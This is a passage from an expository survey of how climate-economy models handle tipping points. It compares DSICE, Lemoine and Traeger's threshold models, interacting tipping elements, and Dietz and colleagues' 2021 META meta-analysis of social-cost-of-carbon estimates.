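Those 32 cases cover every combination of four transition times (5, 50, 100 and 500 years), four final losses (2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of output) and two values of λ (0.0025 and 0.0045). Doubling the final loss roughly doubles the extra tax. A shorter transition also raises the extra tax considerably, especially when λ is high. For a fast and severe event that Lontzek and colleagues still consider plausible, the total tax is more than three times the tax without tipping.

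Discounting accounts for much of the effect of the transition time. Suppose that an economy of constant size permanently loses a fixed share of its output, and that the loss builds up evenly over τ years. At a discount rate r, the present value of the loss is (1 − e^(−rτ))/(rτ) of its value if the full loss came at once. With r at 3%, this fraction is 93% for a 5-year transition, 52% for 50 years and 7% for 500 years. Treating the loss as immediate would therefore nearly double its present value for a 50-year transition and multiply it by fifteen for a 500-year one. The proportions differ in DSICE because the economy grows and the planner can adapt. But the effect is also large in the 2017 paper, which assumes a more risk-averse planner. With a λ of 0.0025 and a known final loss of 10%, Cai and colleagues put the social cost of carbon at $349 per ton of carbon for a 5-year transition and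 $195 for a 200-year one, compared with $94 if there is no tipping risk.

### The extra tax as an insurance premium

Without tipping risk, the carbon tax rises from $36.7 in 2005 to $173 in 2100, an average of 1.68% a year. The extra tax for tipping grows by only 0.81% a year. It starts at about half the ordinary tax, but at that rate it reaches about $41 in 2100, less than a quarter of the ordinary tax that year. The extra tax grows by between 0.43% and 0.96% a year in all 32 cases. Lemoine and Traeger, by contrast, found that tipping risk raises the tax more strongly over time.

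Lontzek and colleagues explain the slow growth by comparing the extra tax to an insurance premium. A household pays more for fire insurance than it can expect to get back, because the payout would come when it needs money most. Similarly, emissions cuts raise expected output, as investment in a factory does, but they also make a very bad outcome less likely. A planner who dislikes risk will therefore accept a lower average return on them than on the factory. Accepting a lower return is equivalent to using a lower discount rate, which gives distant losses substantial weight today. The extra tax is already large at the start, so it rises less as the losses come nearer.

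Cai and colleagues measured this more directly in their 2017 paper. They calculated the harm that one extra ton of carbon would be expected to do in each future year, then found the discount rate at which the total equals the social cost of carbon. For simplicity, they assumed that nobody cuts emissions. The rate is 3.7% a year without tipping and 2.4% with it, which raises the present value of a dollar of damage a century from now from 2.6 cents to 9.3 cents. The rate was still 2.4% when they switched off ordinary warming damage, so that only tipping could do harm. Their explanation is that ordinary damage grows in step with output and so falls most heavily on a rich world, while the loss from tipping has little to do with short-run economic fluctuations. However, the discount for insurance looks modest next to the return on capital, which was 2.6% in the simulation with tipping, only 0.2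 percentage points above the rate for climate harm.

Two other features of the model slow the growth of the extra tax. First, the yearly risk rises in a straight line with temperature, so an extra tenth of a degree adds 0.025 percentage points whether the planet is at 2 °C or 4 °C. On the ordinary damage curve, that tenth costs about twice as much at 4 °C as at 2 °C, so warming raises the ordinary tax through an effect that is absent from the extra tax. Second, the 0.81% describes the mean of 10,000 simulations, and by 2100 tipping has begun in 13.5% of them, which leaves nothing to insure against. If the extra tax drops to zero in those simulations, this alone lowers its average growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year. The difference between 1.68% and 0.81% therefore reflects these features as well as the insurance motive.

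### Why a steeper damage curve does not work

Some modellers had tried to represent tipping in DICE without randomness by making the damage curve steeper. To test this shortcut, Lontzek and colleagues raised the exponent on temperature from 2 to 4 and then to 6. The additional tax then grew faster than the ordinary one, the opposite of what happens when tipping is random.

When warming doubles, damage rises fourfold with an exponent of 2, sixteenfold with 4, and sixty-four-fold with 6. A steeper curve therefore concentrates the damage in the hottest years, which are also the most distant, so the planner can leave most of the effort for later. A random event, by contrast, could happen in any year once the planet is above the baseline, so waiting means running the risk in the meantime.

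On a steeper curve, as on the ordinary one, damage also falls again if the planet cools. Cai and colleagues instead treat tipping as a jump from a lower damage curve to a higher one, where the world stays even after cooling. The same temperature can then come with two different levels of damage, which no single curve can represent, whatever its exponent.

### Damage that is neither instant nor known

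Many models of tipping points assume that the whole impact arrives at once and that the planner knows its size in advance. Kopits, Marten and Wolverton criticised both assumptions in 2014, and the DSICE papers take up their criticism. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) cites estimates by Lenton and colleagues that Arctic summer sea ice might take about ten years to disappear, while the Greenland ice sheet would take more than three hundred. Models with instant damage ignore this difference in timing.

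Cai and colleagues' criticism is accurate for Gjerde and colleagues, whose modelled catastrophe lowers well-being instantly. It is less fair to Lemoine and Traeger, whose climate equations change suddenly but whose economic damage then builds up gradually as the planet warms. Lontzek and colleagues describe this correctly and object more narrowly to the sudden change in climate sensitivity or carbon sinks, which they call scientifically questionable.

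The three phases address only the first half of the complaint, by making the damage take time. In the 2015 tax calculations, the planner still knows that tipping will cost exactly 10% of output and take exactly 50 years. The 2017 paper makes both uncertain by adding states to the Markov chain. When the climate tips, it enters one of three tracks with equal probability. In the standard case, these lead to a final loss of about 2.3%, 5% or 7.7% of output. Each track has five stages, which makes sixteen states including the one before tipping. Each year the climate has the same chance of moving to the next stage, 7.7% if the whole transition lasts 50 years on average, so the actual length varies. Cai and colleagues show one simulation in which the climate tips in 2146 and reaches its final state after 38 years, and another in which it tips in 2102 and takes 69 years.

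DSICE still makes the important simplifying assumption that the planner notices the trigger immediately, as in Lemoine and Traeger's model, and learns at that moment which track the climate is on.

### Uncertain growth and a stronger dislike of risk

The full nine-variable model adds random economic growth and describes the planner's preferences differently. The published version is *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai and Lontzek, 2019). Its main finding is that both economic and climate risks substantially affect the social cost of carbon, which itself becomes hard to predict. The figures below are from the 2017 working paper.

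In DICE, a single number determines both how much the planner dislikes risk and how much the planner dislikes consumption that is uneven over time. These are separate matters. Someone may be happy to live modestly now and well later, yet refuse to gamble with a salary. Epstein–Zin preferences, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced in 1989, use two numbers. The planner first converts the uncertain future into the certain outcome that would be equally good,

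m = [E(U′^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ)),

and then combines it with the present,

U = [(1 − β)·u + β·m^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

Here u is the well-being from this year's consumption, U′ is the value of next year's situation, E is the average over what might happen, and β is the discount factor. The number γ measures risk aversion. Instead of an even chance of 100 or 50, a planner with a γ of 2 would accept as little as 67 for certain, and one with a γ of 10 would accept 54. The planner's willingness to let consumption vary over time is measured by ψ. A planner with a low ψ dislikes giving up consumption now for later generations who will be richer anyway.

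Cai and colleagues chose a γ of 10 and a ψ of 1.5, in line with studies of financial markets. Investors demand much higher returns from shares than from safe assets, and the gap is hard to explain with a lower γ. DICE corresponds to a ψ of 0.5. They subjected productivity to random shocks, let good and bad spells persist, and adjusted the size of the shocks until consumption in the model varied as it had in the United States. For tipping, they used a λ of 0.0035, an average final loss of 5% and an average transition of 50 years.

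| Risks in the model | Social cost of carbon in 2005 ($ per ton of carbon) | Average in 2100 | Level it has a 10% chance of exceeding in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ψ = 0.5 as in DICE | 37 | 180 | – |
| None, ψ = 1.5 | 94 | 389 | – |
| Uncertain growth | 61 | 357 | 667 |
| Tipping | 188 | 620 | 662 |
| Uncertain growth and tipping | 124 | 461 | 844 |

Tipping doubles the social cost of carbon in 2005, from $94 to $188 when growth is certain and from $61 to $124 when it is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Cai and colleagues described a nearly identical $189 as five times the value without tipping, but they were comparing it with a model that had a ψ of 0.5. Switching models raises the cost from $37 to $94 before any risk is added, which accounts for more than a third of the apparent dollar increase.

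Uncertain growth lowers the social cost of carbon from $94 to $61. A planner with a high γ gives great weight to futures in which productivity declines. In those futures the world is poorer and emits less, so warming destroys less output, and extra capital is a better precaution than lower emissions. The direction of the effect depends on ψ, and when ψ is 0.5, the same uncertainty raises the cost from $37 to $60. The effects of growth risk and tipping risk also can't simply be added. Growth risk alone lowers the cost by $33 and tipping risk alone raises it by $94, but together they raise it by only $30.

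Risk aversion matters more when tipping would do more damage. With a λ of 0.0025 and a transition of 5 years, raising γ from 2 to 10 increases the social cost of carbon from $128 to $132 if tipping destroys 2.5% of output, and from $275 to $349 if it destroys 10%. Making the size of that 10% loss uncertain, without changing its average, adds $64 when γ is 10 but only $10 when γ is 2. Cai and colleagues suggest that such differences could help show which climate research would be most valuable, since a better estimate of the damage would reduce the part of the cost that comes from uncertainty about it.

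### Warming by 2 °C and stopping

The difference between the two kinds of hazard is easiest to see when warming stops. Suppose the planet is now 1 °C warmer than in 1900, warms steadily by another 2 °C over 50 years, and then stays at 3 °C above the 1900 level. The table compares DSICE's default hazard with Lemoine and Traeger's threshold-crossing hazard, which is present only while the temperature is reaching new highs, using their upper bound of 7.8 °C. Each of the first three rows gives the probability of tipping in that period if tipping has not already occurred.

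| Period | Threshold-crossing hazard | Level-dependent hazard (DSICE) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years of warming from 1 to 3 °C | 29% | 12% |
| Next 50 years at 3 °C | 0% | 22% |
| Next 100 years at 3 °C | 0% | 39% |
| All 200 years | 29% | 58% |

The 22% comes from 50 years at 2 °C above the baseline, which gives a total hazard of 0.0025 × 2 × 50 = 0.25. If warming levelled off at 2 °C above the 1900 level, the planet would be only 1 °C above the baseline, and the risk over 50 years would be about 12%.

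The ranking reverses for brief temperature peaks. If a planet at 2 °C warms abruptly to 3 °C, stays there for five years and returns, the extra degree adds a little over 1% to the risk in DSICE. Under the threshold-crossing hazard, the same excursion has a 17% chance of triggering tipping, because it covers one of the 5.8 degrees in which the threshold might lie. Cooling the planet back down reduces the danger if the risk is yearly, but does nothing to prevent tipping if the hazard is an unknown threshold.

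Cai and colleagues give a physical reason for preferring the yearly risk. The climate reacts slowly, so heat already in the system may set off a tipping process after the air has stopped warming, or even while it cools. This is a strong argument against declaring a temperature safe as soon as the planet reaches it, but a weaker one for a risk that never fades. The delay eventually ends, and a planet that has spent several centuries at 3 °C without tipping is probably less fragile than people had feared.

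The DSICE planner can't draw that conclusion, because the model treats λ as known. If the planner were unsure of λ, a century without tipping would be evidence for a lower value. Suppose that 0.001 and 0.0045 seem equally likely at first. At 2 °C above the baseline, the probability of avoiding tipping for 100 years is 82% with the lower value and 41% with the higher one, so a century without tipping would make the lower value twice as likely as the higher one. The planner's estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.55% to 0.43%, and would keep falling with each further century without tipping, towards the 0.2% implied by the lower value.

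## Several tipping points that influence one another

The single tipping event in DSICE can stand for any of five parts of the climate, but these parts are connected. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, makes the North Atlantic less salty, which may weaken the ocean circulation that carries heat northwards. One tipping event can therefore make another more likely or more costly. Two studies published in 2016 added such links to versions of DICE and produced very different carbon prices. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, found that the social cost of carbon rises nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, found that the best carbon tax nearly doubles.

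### How one event multiplies the hazard of another

Cai and colleagues give each of the five tipping elements (the parts of the climate that can tip) its own hazard, transition time and final loss of output. As in the simpler DSICE, each hazard is zero up to 1 °C of warming and rises linearly above that.

| Tipping element | Yearly hazard per °C above 1 °C | Transition time (years) | Final loss of output | Largest effect on another hazard |
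|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 0.063% | 50 | 15% | Amazon × 1.55 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.188% | 1,500 | 10% | Atlantic circulation × 2.62 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.104% | 500 | 5% | Greenland × 1.25 |
| Amazon rainforest | 0.163% | 50 | 5% | none |
| El Niño | 0.053% | 50 | 10% | Amazon × 3.06 |

The hazards add up to 0.57% a year per degree, more than twice the single event's 0.25%. If all five events ran their full course, the world would lose 38% of its output.

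The links enter through the formula

hazard of i = bᵢ · (1 + Σ fⱼᵢ) · max{0, T − 1},

where bᵢ is the hazard in the table, T is warming since pre-industrial times, and fⱼᵢ is the effect of element j on element i. The sum includes only elements that have already tipped. At 2 °C, the Atlantic circulation has a hazard of 0.063% a year. The effect of Greenland on it is 1.62, so once Greenland's ice sheet has tipped, the hazard is 2.62 times as high, or 0.165%. If West Antarctica has tipped too, its effect of 0.107 is added and the multiplier becomes 2.73.

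In a few cases, one tipping point makes another less likely. When the Atlantic circulation collapses, less heat reaches Greenland, and the hazard of its ice sheet tipping falls by 23.5%. The order of events matters because if Greenland tips first, the circulation becomes more likely to collapse.

Both the hazards and the multipliers come from the 2009 survey by Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, which was also the source of the single event's hazard. Experts in the survey estimated how much the tipping of one element would change the probability of another tipping. Cai and colleagues used the core experts' average answer for each pair, even where the experts disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative, as they did for West Antarctica's effect on the Atlantic circulation.

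### An example with two events

Suppose event A has a hazard of 0.2% a year. Event B has a hazard of 0.1% a year, which doubles to 0.2% once A has happened. B would cost $20 trillion, while A does no damage of its own.

If the events were independent, the probability of B within a century would be 9.5%. The link raises it to 10.3%. The increase is small because A has only an 18% chance of happening within the century, and if it does happen, it may happen late. But if A happens today, the probability of B within the next century rises to 18.1%.

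Without discounting, a policy that lowers both hazards by a tenth for the whole century avoids expected losses of $210 billion if A has not happened yet and $331 billion if A has just happened. The policy is more valuable after A, even though it can no longer prevent A.

This can reverse if A is harmful in itself. Part of the policy's value then comes from preventing A, and that part disappears when A happens. In this example, the policy is worth less after A than before if A costs more than about $7 trillion.

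### From $15 to $116

Cai and colleagues added tipping points to DICE and also replaced its preferences with Epstein–Zin preferences, which treat the dislike of risk separately from the dislike of uneven consumption over time. Their results for 2010 let readers separate the effects of the two changes.

| Preferences | Tipping points | Social cost of carbon ($ per ton of carbon dioxide) |
|---|---|---|
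| DICE | none | 15 |
| DICE | five, with links | 28 |
| Epstein–Zin | none | 36 |
| Epstein–Zin | five, without links | 109 |
| Epstein–Zin | five, with links | 116 |

The new preferences account for $21 of the $101 increase, before any risk of tipping is included. Five tipping points without links between them add $73, and the links add the remaining $7.

The division depends on the order of the steps, however. With DICE's preferences, the five tipping points add only $13. The change in preferences alone multiplies the cost by 2.4, and tipping alone multiplies it by 1.9. Together they multiply it by nearly 8, rather than the 4.5 that would result if the two effects simply compounded, because the new preferences make the planner care much more about tipping.

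Most of this effect comes from the planner's greater willingness to give up consumption now for the sake of richer generations later, and surprisingly little comes from a greater dislike of risk. Cai and colleagues tested this by keeping the higher willingness to let consumption vary over time (a ψ of 1.5) but setting risk aversion to only 0.67, lower than in DICE. The social cost of carbon was still $104. Raising risk aversion to their standard value of 3.066 added the remaining $12.

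The links add only $7 partly because they have no effect until a first event has happened, and the planner cuts emissions sharply to prevent one. The share of emissions eliminated in 2010 rises from 18% to 56%, and it reaches 100% by 2050. Warming then levels off at around 1.4 °C, close to the temperature below which the model has no tipping risk. The probability of at least one event by 2100 is 11%, compared with 46% on the path that a planner who ignored tipping would choose. The probability of two or more is only 0.7%.

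When Cai and colleagues replaced the average effects with the highest values from the core experts, the social cost of carbon rose only to $121. Other assumptions matter far more. Varying the transition times and final losses gives a range from $50 to $166. If transitions run more slowly on a cooler planet, the cost is $94.

### What happens to the price after a first event

The social cost of carbon makes large jumps in individual simulations that the average doesn't show. In one simulation, Greenland's ice sheet tips first and the cost rises sharply. Greenland resembles event A in the example. Its own damage takes 1,500 years to unfold, so discounting removes most of it, but its tipping makes the most damaging event much more likely. When the Atlantic circulation later tips, the cost falls steeply because the planner can no longer prevent that loss. A shift in El Niño then raises the cost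 slightly by making dieback of the Amazon more likely, and the dieback halves the cost when it happens.

In DSICE with a single tipping point, the social cost of carbon always drops when the tipping event happens. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (Cai, 2020) uses the links between tipping points to explain why studies of a single ice sheet find little reason for stricter policy. Diaz and Keller found this for West Antarctica and Nordhaus for Greenland, and the five-element model gives similar results when the links are removed. A study of Greenland alone leaves out the ice sheet's main contribution to the carbon price, which is the added danger to the Atlantic circulation.

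### Three thresholds and eight worlds

Lemoine and Traeger extended their single-threshold model to include three tipping points, each triggered at an unknown temperature. Two come from the earlier model. In the extended version, the feedback tipping point raises climate sensitivity to 5 °C, and the sink tipping point weakens carbon sinks by 50%. The third, a new damage tipping point, makes losses grow with the cube of warming instead of its square.

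Each of the three thresholds is either crossed or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible worlds, each with its own Bellman equation. As before, Lemoine and Traeger work backwards, starting from the world in which the planet has crossed all three.

For any given rise in temperature, the three events are independent. If a year's warming carries a 3% risk of crossing each threshold, the probability of crossing none is 91.3%, exactly one 8.5%, and two or more about 0.3%. The events influence one another through the climate and the economy. A more sensitive climate warms faster, which makes crossing the other thresholds more likely. The extra warming also makes the damage tipping point more costly, because a steeper damage curve does more harm on a hotter planet.

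In the published version, including the three tipping points lowers peak warming by about 1 °C and raises the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150%. The 2014 draft reports their separate effects on the tax. Without tipping points, the tax in 2015 is $5.7 per ton, which is lower than in the earlier single-threshold model because Lemoine and Traeger removed a part of DICE's damage curve meant to allow for catastrophes. On its own, the damage tipping point adds $2.4 to the tax, the feedback one $1.5 and the sink one $1.1, for a sum of $5.0. All three together raise the tax to $11, an increase about 5% larger than the sum of the separate increases. By 2050 the difference is 30%.

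The tax increase for three tipping points is only slightly larger than the sum of the separate increases, so the draft concludes that interactions "are not crucial for policy". That is too strong, because the small difference is the net result of two opposing effects. An emissions cut made to avoid one threshold also reduces the risk of crossing the others, which by itself would make the combined increase smaller than the sum. Since the combined increase is larger, the links between tipping points must raise the tax by more than this overlap lowers it. The published abstract describes a possible "domino effect" but gives no figure for its size.

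### Why the two studies differ

The nearly eightfold rise is consistent with the near-additivity. The rise is the combined effect of tipping points, links and new preferences, while the near-additivity concerns only whether the effects of several tipping points add up.

On comparable measures, the studies are quite close. Lemoine and Traeger kept DICE's preferences. With those preferences, the five tipping points of Cai and colleagues raise the social cost of carbon from $15 to $28, which is also nearly a doubling. The links are modest in both studies too. In the five-element model with Epstein–Zin preferences, they increase the extra cost due to tipping from $73 to $80, or by about 10%. (This isn't quite the same test as the one in the draft, which compares the joint effect with separate runs for each tipping point.)

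Cai and colleagues attribute the gap between the studies to differences in both tipping points and preferences. Judging by their own figure of $28, preferences seem to explain most of it. Still, the similarity of the increases under DICE's preferences is partly a coincidence, since the models differ in several ways that could offset one another.

The links between tipping points are one such difference. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, a planner who has crossed the feedback threshold can limit the risk of further crossings by cutting emissions enough to stop the temperature from rising. In the five-element model, the loss of Greenland's ice sheet makes the Atlantic circulation more likely to tip at every temperature above 1 °C. The planner can reduce that risk by cooling the planet but can't remove the link.

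The damages also differ. Lemoine and Traeger's tipping points cause harm only through warming, so the planner can limit the loss after tipping by keeping the planet cooler. In the other model, the collapse of the Atlantic circulation eventually reduces output by 15% regardless of temperature. Such losses are large, but they build slowly and are unlikely under the best policy, so the expected loss from tipping is only 0.53% of output in 2100 and 1.89% in 2200.

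The models also differ in the form of the hazard. DSICE's planner faces a yearly risk of tipping and aims to keep warming close to 1 °C, while Lemoine and Traeger's planner faces a risk of crossing a threshold and lets the planet warm to just below 3 °C. Cai, who helped build DSICE, objects that Lemoine and Traeger did not derive their hazard from expert surveys.

### Newer evidence on the links

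Research since 2016 has drawn more attention to links that stabilise the climate. Sinet (2026) argues in *A place for stabilization alongside tipping cascades* that dominoes are a poor image for these links, because a falling domino can only knock over the next one. The 2025 assessment that Sinet cites classified 15 of 20 links between tipping elements as destabilising, four as stabilising and one as unclear. Some stabilising links may be strong. In simulations by Pöppelmeier and Stocker, the cooling that follows a collapse of the Atlantic circulation practically stops Greenland's melting at about 3 °C of global warming. By comparison, the multiplier in the five-element model lowers Greenland's hazard by less than a quarter.

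The direction of a link can also depend on timing, which a fixed multiplier can't represent. *West Antarctic Meltwater can Prevent an AMOC Collapse* (Sinet et al., 2025) simulates the release of meltwater from both ice sheets. The meltwater can make the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) more or less resilient, depending on when it arrives and for how long. In some cases, the collapse of West Antarctica's ice sheet prevents the circulation from collapsing.

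*A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2026) estimated the combined effect of such links among nine parts of the climate. It treated the links as multipliers on the probability of collapse, as the 2009 survey had done, and tried 500 sets of plausible strengths. Unlike in DSICE, a part that has tipped can recover, though ten times more slowly than it collapsed. The links raised the total risk only slightly, because a collapse of the Atlantic circulation protects other parts.

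The effects on single elements were much larger. At 3 °C, the links raised the long-run risk to the Atlantic circulation by around 30%. Greenland's long-run risk fell as the planet warmed from 1.7 to 4 °C, because a collapse of the circulation became more likely and would cool the ice sheet.

Most of these effects appear after 2100, so discounting greatly reduces their weight in today's carbon price. The new work therefore gives no reason to think that the $7 for links is far too low, although neither Sinet nor Bara and colleagues calculate a carbon price. The strength of individual links remains very uncertain. In the 2009 survey, the loss of Greenland's ice sheet could make a collapse of the Atlantic circulation up to ten times as likely, while the five-element model uses a factor of 2.62. Bara and colleagues still had to take their numbers from that survey, and they note that the Global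 Tipping Points Report of 2025 no longer rates the strength of the links.

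## Combining eight tipping points: the 2021 meta-analysis by Dietz and colleagues

In many of the models described so far, the modeller chooses how much tipping costs. In the five-element model, for example, Cai and colleagues set the loss from a collapse of the Atlantic circulation at 15% of output. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) tried instead to derive the cost from physical changes, such as melting ice that raises sea levels and floods coasts.

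Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers that model the economic consequences of at least one climate tipping point, and judged that 21 had geophysical foundations, meaning at least a simplified version of the physics. The others include some of the best-known work in the field. As examples of unrealistic shortcuts, Dietz and colleagues list an instant jump in climate sensitivity (Lemoine and Traeger), an arbitrary cut in world output (Lontzek and colleagues) and a one-off permanent loss of well-being (Gjerde and colleagues).

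### Why averaging the studies does not work

An ordinary meta-analysis combines several estimates of the same effect. If ten trials test one drug, a weighted average of their results is usually more reliable than any single trial. The tipping-point papers cover eight different effects, including the cost of thawing permafrost (ground that normally stays frozen all year) and the cost of losing the West Antarctic ice sheet, so averaging their estimates would be meaningless.

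Adding up the estimates would make more sense, but the papers differ in too many other ways. They assume different emissions and discount rates, and some report the total cost of a tipping point while others report the cost of one more ton of carbon dioxide. A sum would also leave out any effect of one tipping point on another.

Dietz and colleagues therefore carried out what they call a structural meta-analysis, which combines the models rather than their results. They recoded the part of each model that represents a tipping point and connected these modules to a single integrated assessment model called META. They could then switch each module on or off while holding everything else constant. They kept the original equations and parameters, adding to them only where necessary, for example to assign a probability to a "what if" scenario. This keeps the synthesis faithful to the literature,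 including its faults. The two ice-sheet modules, for instance, produce less sea-level rise than the more detailed ice models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviewed in its fifth assessment.

In META, emissions, population and economic growth follow a fixed scenario, with moderate warming in the main results. Dietz and colleagues calculate the SCC from 10,000 pairs of runs, one with and one without a pulse of extra emissions in 2020. Each pair uses randomly drawn values for the uncertain parameters (Monte Carlo simulation). The result is the harm from an extra ton on that emissions path. Lemoine and Traeger's model and DSICE instead have a planner who can respond to the danger by emitting less.

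### Gradual processes and sudden events

META contains two types of module. In a process module, the change follows the temperature step by step. For example, warming thaws some permafrost, which releases carbon dioxide and methane, and these gases cause a little more warming and thawing, so the permafrost has no single tipping date. In an event module, tipping can happen in any period, with a probability that rises with temperature, as in DSICE. The damage can build slowly even though the event starts suddenly. For example, the sea still rises slowly once the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to disintegrate.

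| Tipping point | Type of module | What it changes in the model | Effect on the SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean methane hydrates | Event | Releases methane | +13.1% |
| Permafrost | Process | Releases carbon dioxide and methane | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Event | Raises sea level | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | Process | Raises sea level | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | Process | Changes India's output through floods and droughts | +1.3% |
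| Amazon rainforest | Event | Releases carbon dioxide | +0.1% |
| Atlantic circulation | Event | Changes how warming is spread between countries | −1.4% |
| Arctic sea ice and land snow | Process | Changes how much sunlight the surface absorbs | −1.7% |
| All eight | | | +24.5% |

Whether a module represents a tipping point as an event or a process depends on the modeller as well as the physics. The five-element model represents the loss of Greenland's ice sheet as an event, while META represents it as a process because its module copies a 2019 model by Nordhaus in which the ice melts gradually as the planet warms.

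The two types of module also behave differently in a simulation. Suppose that extra emissions raise the probability of an ice sheet's collapse from 20% to 20.01%, and that each pair of runs compares the outcome with and without those emissions. With a process module, nearly every pair would show slightly more melting. With an event module, only about one pair in 10,000 would contain a collapse caused by the extra emissions, but the difference in that pair would be very large. The average difference may be the same for both modules, but estimating it reliably takes far more runs with an event module.

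Dietz and colleagues define a tipping point broadly, as a change that a small disturbance can set off in a large part of the Earth system. The change may be gradual and even reversible, so some of the eight would not count as tipping points under Lemoine and Traeger's stricter definition. The broad definition is useful in practice because limiting the study to abrupt changes would have left out permafrost, which has the second-largest effect on the SCC.

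### An increase of about a quarter

Together, the eight tipping points raise the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5%, from $52.03 to $64.80 per ton of carbon dioxide. Most of the increase comes from permafrost and methane hydrates, which are ice-like deposits under the seabed that trap methane. Their separate effects add up to 21.5 percentage points.

The estimate for hydrates is also among the least certain. It changes little when Dietz and colleagues vary the hazard rate or the duration of the release, but it depends heavily on the amount of methane. The release scenarios in the two available studies raise the SCC by between 4.1% and 49.2%.

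The Amazon's effect is tiny because META's module counts only the carbon released by dieback. The module comes from the five-element model, where dieback releases 50 billion tons of carbon over 50 years, equal to about five years of current emissions from fossil fuels and industry. In that model, dieback also reduces world output by 5%, which META leaves out. Dietz and colleagues note that other costs of losing the forest could be considerable.

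Two tipping points lower the SCC. When the Atlantic circulation slows, it carries less heat northwards, so some countries, especially in north-western Europe, warm less. The effect of Arctic ice and snow is a correction to the standard climate model. Standard estimates of climate sensitivity assume that the feedback from melting ice and snow is constant, but it weakens as less ice remains to melt. Accounting for this raises projected temperatures somewhat in the short term and lowers them in the long term.

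The effects of the eight tipping points, calculated one at a time, also add up to 24.5%. This resembles Lemoine and Traeger's result that the tax increases for three tipping points nearly add up, and again there are opposing effects within the total. The six tipping points that cause net costs raise the SCC by 27.6% when their separate effects are added, and by 28.9% when they operate together. The separate effects of the other two lower it by a total of 3.1 percentage points, but adding them to the first six lowers it by 4.4 points. META includes 44 of the 56 possible effects of one tipping point on another. Many work through temperature, and estimates for the rest come from the 2009 expert survey that Cai and colleagues also used.

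Tipping points raise the SCC far more in some runs than in most. In the main simulations, the expected SCC rises by about 25%, which is more than the increase in three quarters of the runs. Half of the runs show an increase below 18.8% and three quarters show one below 22.5%, but in the most extreme 0.5% of runs the increase exceeds 132%. Dietz and colleagues also pooled simulations that vary the emissions scenario, the preferences and the details of the modules. In this wider sample, the expected increase is 42.8%, and tipping points at least double the SCC in roughly 10% of runs. The paper's abstract gives the 10% directly after the main result of about 25%, but the two figures come from different sets of simulations.

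Greater risk aversion gives the tail more weight. When the parameter that governs both risk aversion and aversion to uneven consumption is raised from 1.5 to 2, tipping points increase the expected SCC by 58.2%, while the median increase is only 22.0%.

The 24.5% increase is about half of what Lontzek and colleagues found for a single tipping point, and far below the nearly eightfold rise in the five-element model. Different preferences explain part of the gap with the five-element model, but the assumed damages also differ greatly. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation is the costliest tipping event in that model but a slight benefit in META, where a slowdown affects only national temperatures.

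### Level losses and growth losses

All these results depend on whether damage lasts. A level loss lowers output once, after which the economy grows at its old rate. Tipping in DSICE causes this kind of loss. A growth loss lowers the rate of growth, so output falls further behind its original path for as long as the loss continues. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, a level loss of 10% sets output back by a little over five years. A fall in growth from 2% to 1.8% would hardly be noticeable at first, but after 54 years output would be more than 10% lower than without the change.

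Economists disagree about which description fits climate damage, so META includes both. Each year's growth and damage apply to a starting income,

starting income = φ · (last year's income if there had been no climate damage) + (1 − φ) · (last year's actual income),

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the economy starts each year as though no damage had ever occurred, and only the current year's damage counts. If φ is 0, it starts from where the damage left it, and all past losses remain. At 0.5, half of any loss carries over to the next year. A one-time loss of 10% would then shrink to 5% after one year, 2.5% after two, and 0.3% after five.

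The next table uses the formula to show how far income falls below its no-damage path in a simple case where damage takes 1% of income every year.

| φ | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (level loss only) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 0 (growth loss only) | 39.5% | 63.4% |

For any φ above zero, the gap eventually stops growing because recovery from old losses balances new ones. At zero there is no recovery, so the gap keeps widening.

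META's results follow a similar pattern. The percentage that tipping points add to the SCC changes fairly little over most of the range of φ, then jumps when φ is zero. At that point, the SCC without tipping points rises to thousands of dollars, and tipping points add another 87%. The extra warming they cause reduces growth a little each year, and these reductions accumulate.

Dietz and colleagues set φ at 0.5 for their main results because the evidence was too tentative to favour either extreme. In 2022 they wrote that the latest evidence did not support pure growth losses, so the 87% is an extreme case rather than a likely one. *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake* (Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo, 2025) uses a version of META that sets φ at 0.25, based on later empirical work, so three quarters of each year's loss carries over to the next.

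### The dispute over a loss of 1.4%

Dietz and colleagues also fitted a curve to the consumption lost to tipping points at each temperature, so that others could add it to their own models. The loss is about 1% at 3 °C of warming and 1.4% at 6 °C, though it exceeds 4% in some runs.

In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled...* (2022), Keen, Lenton and colleagues sharply disputed the second figure. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist, had helped build the five-element model. Keen and colleagues call it "inconceivable" that consumption would be only 1.4% lower in a world 6 °C warmer with every tipping point crossed. The Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago. They also reject the idea that losing the Atlantic circulation could benefit the world economy, citing research that predicts a catastrophic decline in food production.

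Keen and colleagues' other main criticism is of the damage curve for harm outside markets, such as harm to ecosystems and health, which Dietz and colleagues took from an older model called MERGE. The curve sets this harm at 2% of income at 2.5 °C of warming and makes it grow with the square of warming, so it reaches 100% only at 17.7 °C. Keen and colleagues point out that the 2% came from government spending on the environment in the mid-1990s, when the planet had warmed by only 0.5 °C. The same type of curve reaches 100% at about 3.5 °C if it is fitted to that temperature instead.

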